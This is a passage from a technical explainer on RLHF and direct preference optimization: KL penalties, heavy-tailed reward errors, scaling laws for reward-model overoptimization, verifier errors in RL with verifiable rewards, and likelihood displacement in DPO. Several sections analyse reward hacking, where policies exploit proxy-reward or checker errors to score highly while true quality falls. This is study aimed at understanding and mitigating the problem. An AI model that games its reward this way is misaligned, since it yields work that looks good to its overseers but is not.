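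If the chance of an error above t is instead e^(−t), the same change raises the average error by about 10 and the KL divergence by about 10 nats. With this lighter tail, extreme errors are so rare that reaching them uses up the KL budget.

It is less clear that training would find such policies. Kwa and colleagues say that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that with a fixed β the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. When the score is already huge, a policy at its KL limit can gain more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

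Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never generate it. Using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

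This is reassuring about those two models, but it only covers the tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are also independent of true quality, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward rises without limit as β shrinks. Without independence, this can fail even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. They give an example in which true quality is normally distributed and the reward model has errors only on mediocre responses. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and strong selection brings the average true quality back to its starting value.

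They suspect this kind of dependence explains why true quality falls in practice even though reward models look light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works.

Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it also removes distinctions between extreme outcomes. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Clipping seems less risky when the reward is only a rough proxy for quality.

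### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as a policy moves away from the reference. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

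For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d), where d = √KL

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. The curve rises, peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and then falls. If the formula continues to hold, the gain falls to zero when d reaches e times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence in nats is about 7.4 times as large. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same form fits the win rates of policies trained by direct methods.

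Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and roughly the same α, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

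The proxy's score eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, the same form as Mroueh's limit. The budget inequality is consistent with a fall in the gold reward but doesn't imply one. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing text outside the range the proxy was trained on.

They also varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and proxy the same size. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty got higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. The well-known curves therefore describe training without an explicit KL penalty.

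The finding fits the budget inequality, which depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, not on whether a penalty, a target or early stopping limited the movement. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also discourages large steps away from the most recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the reference even when the explicit penalty is zero.

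KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. The main alternative to reinforcement learning in these experiments was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning diverged much further for the same gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the highest reward theoretically possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and a newer variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), fell well short. Some of the divergence these algorithms produce evidently comes from changes that don't increase the reward.

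### How many nats the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is suitable for a given prompt. (This σ measures the spread of true rewards, not errors.) With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

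σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit in K comes from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and the limit in M comes from counting the responses that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data give no information about any others. On average, only 2pM of those responses suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ·√(2·log(2pM)) above the mean. Once K exceeds log(pM), extra nats can only help the policy choose among responses that the comparisons can't distinguish.

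The best KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 nats. If p is 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the useful budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the maximum gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when both the data and the budget are large.

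They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each dataset size M, they recorded the highest gold reward across all n in best-of-n sampling. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment can't really separate it from √(log M). The larger proxies favored √(log M) more clearly. The pattern held with noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold ranking, and when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting over a pool of sampled responses.

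These results are strong evidence that the returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. The evidence for the budget rule is more indirect, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the KL divergence at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies in these tests, and they leave both policy training and human labels to future work. Their model also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a reward model generalizes, which the parameter p represents only crudely.

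### Training without a KL term

Many developers now omit the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers. This method is common for mathematics and code. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, because policies tend to exploit learned reward models. It also drops the KL term, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The published breakdown attributes that improvement to other changes, so it doesn't show how much dropping the penalty helped.

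*Olmo 3* (2025) calls omitting the KL penalty common practice and reports that doing so caused neither overoptimization nor instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Another reason to drop the penalty is that it requires keeping a second model in memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because both models wouldn't fit on the two available GPUs.

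The budget inequality suggests why this can work. If the checker never makes mistakes, σ is zero, and so is the allowed error at any KL divergence. The penalty then has no errors to protect against, though it still affects which correct answers the policy gives. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the optimal policy is degenerate. Any policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, including one that gives the same answer in the same words every time. With a penalty, correct answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the penalty mainly as a way to choose a target distribution.

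Real checkers make mistakes, and the penalty is an awkward remedy for them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the reference's responses to a problem are correct, and 1 in 100 are wrong but accepted by the checker. Both kinds earn the same reward, so the tilted policy produces accepted wrong answers ten times as often as correct ones, whatever the value of β. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) observes that the penalty limits the size of the change in the policy but not its direction. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it pulled the policy back toward the reference's mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepted. This pull helps only if the reference's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

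The KL penalty is still standard when the reward comes from a learned model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it in the usual objective for RLHF. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares it with alternatives. In most cases, training without regularization improved only modestly on the starting policy, and training with a KL penalty did reasonably well. Gradient regularization, which favors policies whose expected reward changes little when their parameters shift slightly, generally did best. Its advantage over the KL penalty was clearest when the reward model was weak.

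## How direct preference optimization turns the solution into a training loss

The tilting formula goes from a reward to its optimal policy, as RLHF does. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so one can judge a policy by how well that reward fits the human comparisons, and train the policy until the fit is good.

### Deriving the loss

Taking logarithms of the tilting formula and solving for the reward gives, as before,

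r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

Z(x) is out of reach for text, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β·log Z(x), and it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β·log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β·log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

This expresses human preferences using only the optimal policy and the reference. The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the policy being trained, π, in its place. The resulting score is the implicit reward:

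r̂(x,y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

L = −E[log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l))]

The average is over the comparisons in the dataset. This is the same loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, with r̂ in place of the reward model's output. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, says people often miss that DPO is still learning a reward model. DPO skips RLHF's subsequent search for the best policy because its policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. Tilting π_ref by exp(r̂/β) multiplies it by π/π_ref, which gives π.

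The three-response example from earlier, with β = 1, shows what happens to the numbers.

| Response | Reward | π_ref | π* | Implicit reward of π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

Each implicit reward is lower than the original reward by log Z, or 1.143, so the differences between rewards are unchanged. A's reward is still 1 higher than B's, and C's is still 1 higher than A's, so the predicted preferences are also the same.

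The Z terms also cancel when a person ranks several responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The Z terms would not cancel in a comparison between responses to different prompts, because they differ from prompt to prompt.

### Why the implicit reward loses nothing

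The probabilities π(y|x) must add up to one, so an implicit reward r̂ must make the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference equal one. In the example, the original rewards of 1, 0 and 2 give an average of 3.137, so they can't be the implicit rewards of any policy.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the restriction is harmless. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some f(x), which depends on the prompt but not on the response. Adding f(x), like adding a constant, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so one can use any member of an equivalence class.

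Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that every equivalence class contains an implicit reward if β is positive and π_ref gives every response a nonzero probability. Subtracting β·log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this implicit reward, which equals β·log(π*/π_ref) by the formula for r(x,y) above.

Each class also contains only one implicit reward. Adding a nonzero f(x) to it would multiply all the policy's probabilities for prompt x by exp(f(x)/β), so they would no longer add up to one. In the example, the rewards (1, 0, 2), (11, 10, 12) and (−0.143, −1.143, 0.857) all belong to the same class, but only the last is the implicit reward of a policy.

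Rafailov and colleagues see a practical advantage in this choice. The level of an explicit reward doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it can make PPO's gradient estimates noisy, so PPO implementations subtract a baseline, such as the output of a learned value function or the reward of a human-written response. Implicit rewards need no baseline because their normalization already fixes the level.

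### The gradient

Call the difference r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) the margin. The derivative of −log σ(margin) with respect to the margin is −σ(−margin). Since π_ref is frozen, only the terms in log π contribute to the rest of the gradient:

∇L = −β·E[ σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)) ]

The difference in the last brackets is the direction that makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response would be preferred. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. The weight is 0.12 for a pair that the policy orders correctly with a margin of 2, and 0.88 for a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin.

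The weight also determines where training settles. Suppose many people compare A with B, and 73% prefer A. The comparisons that A won push the margin up by a total of 0.73·σ(−margin), and those that B won push it down by 0.27·σ(margin). The two pushes balance at a margin of about 1, which is the reward difference that produces a 73% preference. If each pair appears in the data only once, the opposing push can come only from similar pairs.

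Without the weight, the forces would stay at 0.73 and 0.27 and the margin would grow forever. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, an unweighted method that raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l). The trained model's summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens of times. The researchers attribute this to lowering probabilities without constraint, since a log-probability can fall without limit.

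### The training procedure

DPO takes four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. In the original recipe, the reference policy writes two responses to each prompt and people choose between them. Developers can also reuse existing datasets.

2. Choose the reference. This is normally the supervised model that wrote the responses. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune another one on the preferred responses, to bring the reference closer to the text in the dataset.

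3. Choose β. Their default was 0.1, with 0.5 for summarization. A smaller β lets the policy move further, because a reward difference of 1 then requires a larger change in log-probabilities (10 nats when β is 0.1, but 2 nats when it is 0.5).

4. Train. For each response, compute two log-probabilities, one under the policy and one under the reference. Put the four numbers for the pair into the loss, and update the policy.

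For example, suppose the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the reference gives it −45. For the rejected response, the policy gives −50 and the reference gives −49. The log-ratios are +3 and −1, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The loss is −log σ(0.4) ≈ 0.51, and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.40.

The core of direct preference optimization takes only a few lines of code, and training doesn't require keeping a reward model or value function in memory. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, adds that developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance because that model never changes. This cuts peak memory use by about half.

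Getting good results was harder than the code suggests. The paper came out in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that it took until about that fall for people to find the right data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. (Rafailov and colleagues had used one in a million.)

The preference data have also changed since then. According to Lambert, most developers now use labels from a strong language model instead of from people. Some skip the labeling and take the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. The Olmo 3 developers, for instance, paired responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

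### What the equivalence assumes

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimizing the same objective as RLHF. For DPO to arrive at the optimal policy for people's true reward, four things have to be true:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they don't, fitting the model still gives a definite answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that it finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the real preferences, with the most weight on the pairs that the data compare most often.

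- The policy class is expressive enough. The derivation assumes that a policy can be any probability distribution, but a network with finitely many parameters can't represent them all. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO picks the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. If the network can express the true reward, the result is the RLHF policy.

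- The reference has full support, meaning that it gives every response some probability. Language models meet this condition on paper, because exponentiating the logits never gives exactly zero. Many of the probabilities are still far too small to matter in practice.

- The data cover all responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that offline methods such as DPO need this to be sure of reaching the optimal policy. The comparisons also have to be connected. If people compare A only with B and C only with D, nothing in the data determines whether A is better than C.

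Pukdee and colleagues also find that if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with reward log(p₊/p₋). Pairing a strong model with a weak one meets this condition if the strong model's response is always labeled as preferred. The ideal DPO policy is then the reference policy multiplied by (p₊/p₋)^(1/β) and renormalized. This reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a response, which may not match what people want.

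With unlimited data and perfect optimization, whether DPO or RLHF performs better depends on what the networks can represent. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods do equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the optimal policy. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. In the opposite case, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

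A narrower equivalence holds for any amount of data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reward models and the policies can express the same reward functions, and that the best-fitting policy is among those available. Under these assumptions, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if both are optimized perfectly, though that policy may be bad if the comparisons were few or unrepresentative.

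Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the derivation of DPO also requires a reference policy that does not favor the less preferred response too strongly. Suppose people prefer B to A with a reward difference of 1, but the reference favors A by 100 to 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds for B by 2.7, so it still favors A by 37 to 1. They conclude that the derivation fails here because the substitution into the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the optimal policy prefers what people prefer.

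The algebra doesn't need that assumption, because the substitution is an identity and holds however badly the reference ranks the pair. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss is also lowest when the policy favors A by 37 to 1, so the two methods still agree. The example does show that DPO rewards improvement over the reference and doesn't require the policy to rank the pair correctly. A smaller β would help in this case. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy favors B by 220 to 1.

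### The 2023 experiments

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three other methods from the same period that were also meant to avoid reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF penalizes the policy unless the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set amount. RRHF and PRO learn from ranked lists of responses. None of their losses contains the ratio π/π_ref, so they lack DPO's direct link to the KL-penalized objective.

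Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They used it to label six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 openings, marking the one with the more positive score in each pair as preferred. Because they knew the true reward, they could plot it against KL divergence from the reference, and they did so for 22 training runs across several methods and penalty strengths.

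DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version had no reward-model error, so its shortfall must have come from the optimization, which fits the later evidence that PPO uses more KL divergence than it needs to. However, the task was easy for DPO because the texts were short and the labels were plentiful and free of human disagreement.

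The second task was summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β, so they thought DPO might do better with more tuning.

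In a head-to-head comparison of the two methods, human raters preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. The sample of 272 implies a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the lead was probably real but could have been small. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary 47% of the time when it was asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when it was also asked to consider concision. The main results used the prompt that mentioned concision because it generally matched the human judgments better.

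Rafailov and colleagues also tested the summarizers on unfamiliar text, using news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. DPO did better even though PPO had trained on additional unlabeled Reddit prompts, which DPO did not use and which could have helped PPO generalize. The researchers treated this result only as initial evidence.

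The third task was answering a single message in a dialogue, using a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. DPO did about as well as best-of-n sampling with 128 responses, which takes far more compute to run. It was also the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred responses in the dataset. The task provides little evidence about PPO, because the one PPO-trained model tested did no better than the base model.

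These results were good evidence that DPO could match PPO on small models with much less effort. Swamy and colleagues note that later comparisons have mostly favored methods that generate new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues left open how overoptimization would appear without an explicit reward model. DPO's win rate in the dialogue task fell slightly as training went on, and they asked whether this might be an example of overoptimization.

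## What happens to the KL penalty when the reward is implicit

In RLHF the reward is fixed, so moving the policy away from the reference improves the objective only if the gain in expected reward exceeds the KL penalty. DPO's implicit reward depends on the policy itself and rises for any response that the policy makes more likely.

### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

DPO's policy, as noted earlier, is already optimal for its own implicit reward. The same is true of any policy π that gives every response a nonzero probability. If r̂ is the implicit reward of π, the penalized score of another policy π′ is

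E_π′[r̂(x,y)] − β·KL(π′‖π_ref) = −β·KL(π′‖π)

This is never positive and is zero only when π′ equals π, so π is the unique optimum. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version that covers other divergences, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the KL case directly.

A policy's average implicit reward always equals its KL penalty, even if the policy is terrible, because both are the average of β·log(π/π_ref) under π. Suppose a policy answers a prompt half the time with a piece of gibberish that the reference would write once in a trillion attempts, and otherwise copies the reference. With β = 0.1, the gibberish has an implicit reward of 2.7. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 13.1 nats, so its penalty and its average implicit reward are both 1.31.

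Optimality alone therefore does not limit the KL divergence. For an explicit reward with range R, the optimal policy's divergence is at most R/β. The range of an implicit reward is β times the range of the log-ratios, so the same bound becomes the range of the log-ratios, which holds for any policy. A meaningful limit requires bounding the implicit reward. Huang and colleagues' guarantee, for a variant of DPO with a different divergence, assumes that the implicit rewards have a bounded range, and their algorithm clips reward differences in the loss.

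Plain DPO trains the implicit reward only through comparisons between responses in the dataset. It never samples from the policy, so it never computes KL(π‖π_ref). *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) shows that the loss determines little of the original penalty. If the penalty instead sums π·log(π/π_ref) over only the responses in the dataset, substituting the new objective's solution into the Bradley–Terry model produces exactly the same DPO loss.

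Under the narrower penalty, if some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every response in the data, the optimal policy gives each response in the data at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This is because p·log(p/p_ref) is lowest at p = p_ref/e, and the removed probability can move to unseen responses without penalty. The full KL divergence would penalize that shift. This result doesn't show that DPO training produces such a policy, but it means that a low DPO loss is not evidence that the policy is close to the reference overall.

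### Near-certain preferences

The gap for one comparison is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, and the margin is β times the gap. If a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, for any positive β. The minimum is at an infinite gap, where the rejected response has zero probability.

A larger β shrinks the gap needed for a given fitted preference, but it doesn't change where the loss is lowest:

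| Fitted preference | Gap at β = 1 | Gap at β = 0.5 | Gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 9.2 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 13.8 | 69 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At DPO's default β of 0.1, fitting a 99% preference requires the two responses' log-ratios to the reference policy to differ by about 46 nats. This changes the odds between the responses by a factor of about 10^20 from their value under the reference policy.

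A large gap doesn't imply a large KL divergence. If the gap comes from making an already rare response even rarer, KL(π‖π_ref) hardly changes. This is still risky, because a network usually can't make such an extreme change to one response without affecting others.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL term gets weaker as preferences approach certainty, and that small datasets make this worse. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. If three people compare the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose the more popular response. If they do, the best fit to their labels is a 100% preference, and the best-fitting policy never gives the other response, whatever β is.

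Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset had one comparison for each pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. The policy had one adjustable parameter per response, and they trained it for 18,000 steps, repeating each setting ten times. At every β they tried, the DPO policy ended up always choosing A. DPO also reduced the probability of a response to zero if that response never won. They expect this second problem to be much more common in real data. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, most responses appear only once or twice and may never win.

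*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes training on many comparisons, under the simplifying assumption that each margin is a linear function of the change in the network's parameters. Training is then ordinary logistic regression. If some change in the parameters would satisfy every label, the direction of the update converges to the one with the largest minimum margin. The size of the update keeps growing, because a bigger step in that direction always lowers the loss. β multiplies all the margins equally, so it doesn't change the direction.

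RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss, so the best-fitting explicit rewards are infinite in these cases too. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF handles them better because its reward models underfit. Developers regularize the reward model, so it gives moderate rewards even for pairs whose labels all agree. The KL penalty is then weighed against a finite reward. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

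Suppose reward-model training stops when the rewards for a pair differ by 2. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy has a gap of 4 nats for that pair, and training the policy longer doesn't change that optimum. In DPO, the gap keeps growing as long as training continues.

This plausibly explains why RLHF is more robust, but the robustness would come from how people train reward models, not from the objective. A reward model trained to convergence on the same labels would not provide it. Azar and colleagues' experiments also included no explicit reward model for comparison. Their remedy, identity preference optimization, replaces the logistic loss with one that has a finite target for the gap.

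### Responses outside the data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses linear algebra to show how much freedom the comparisons leave the policy. It represents each comparison as a vector with an entry for every possible response to every prompt: +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one, and 0 for all others. The dot product of this vector with the policy's log-ratios is the gap for that comparison, and the DPO loss depends only on these gaps.

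Stacking the vectors gives a matrix with one row per comparison. With 100,000 rows, it can determine at most 100,000 combinations of log-ratios, far fewer than the number of possible responses to even one prompt. The matrix is therefore highly rank-deficient, so the log-ratios can change in infinitely many ways without changing any gap. The probabilities for each prompt must still add up to one, but responses outside the dataset can gain any probability that the others lose.

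The paper illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible responses. One label says that response 1 is better than response 2, and another label says the opposite. Nobody has compared response 3 with anything. If the reference gives each response a third of the probability, the loss is lowest when responses 1 and 2 are equally likely, and it doesn't matter how likely they are:

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Loss per comparison | KL from reference |
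|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.69 | 0 |
| No response 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Nearly all response 3 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.69 | 1.09 |

A KL penalty on the policy's own samples would break this tie in favor of the reference. The DPO loss contains no such term, so all three policies are equally good solutions.

The contradictory labels in the example give the loss a minimum at a finite gap, but the loss doesn't fully determine the policy for an ordinary comparison either. If people prefer response 1 to response 2, a policy with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% has the same loss as one with 0.8%, 0.1% and 99.1%, because the odds between the first two responses are 8 to 1 in both. Azar and colleagues point out that their own loss also has infinitely many solutions when the data leave out a response that the policy can produce.

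An explicit reward model also has to extrapolate to unseen responses, but its scores are fixed before policy training starts, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy can shift toward high-scoring responses. In DPO, assigning a higher reward to an unseen response means making that response more likely.

In practice, training starts at the reference policy and follows the gradient, so it doesn't pick a solution at random. To see which kind of solution it finds, the researchers built a toy version of text generation in which a policy picks one of three actions at each step, tracing a path through a tree. A small recurrent network first learned to imitate three demonstration paths, then trained on a single comparison between two of them. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, each with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

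All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, often to just a few of them, and the trends were similar at every β. The paths in the comparison, including the preferred one, tended to lose probability. In one DPO run the preferred path kept much of its probability, but repeated runs with the same data and β gave quite different results, as one would expect if the loss has many solutions. The researchers deliberately made the data extremely scarce, so the experiment shows that training can go wrong in this way but gives little idea of how often it does with real models.

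They also suggest why a small β could make things worse. At the token level, the soft value of a prefix depends on the values of all possible next tokens, including ones that never appear in the data. When β is small, this soft value is close to the value of the best next token, so overestimating one token is enough to make a prefix look good. Offline reinforcement learning has long had the same problem with actions missing from its data.

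### When preferred responses become less likely

The gap between the two log-ratios can grow even while both responses lose probability. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-probability from −45 to −50 and the rejected one's from −49 to −70. The preferred response has lost 5 nats and the rejected one 21, so the gap is 16 nats. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.18, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to give the preferred response.

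*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It describes the displacement as benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Displacement wouldn't happen on a single pair if every response had its own adjustable logit. A training step would raise the preferred response's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount, and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred response could only become more likely. A real network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so lowering the probability of one response can also lower the probability of a similar one.

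Razin and colleagues work out how this happens when each response is a single token. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, called an unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Increasing the gap moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logits of all tokens whose unembeddings point the same way. If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and what remains may point toward tokens with quite different meanings.

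For example, suppose that unembeddings have only two coordinates, with No at (1, 1), Never at (1, −0.5) and Yes at (−1, 2). The first coordinate distinguishes negative answers from positive ones. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, (0, 1.5), whose first coordinate is zero because both answers are negative. One step of that size raises the logit of No by 1.5 and that of Yes by 3, and lowers that of Never by 0.75. If the model began with No at 85%, Yes at 10% and Never at 5%, it ends with No at 65%, Yes at 34% and Never at 0.4%. The loss falls because No is now 161 times as likely as Never, up from 17 times, but the model is also much more likely to answer Yes, the opposite of the preferred answer.

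The same thing happened in real models. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to output the preferred token, then trained it with DPO on one prompt. The table shows the preferred token's probability at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
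|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of no, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of no, but also yes and Yeah |

The first row is harmless because the model's answer still means yes. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to answers with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier explanations attributed such shifts to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Here they occur with a single prompt and one-token answers, so neither long responses nor large datasets are necessary.

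For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the comparisons in a public dataset by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, a simpler measure of how similar two texts are, didn't predict displacement.

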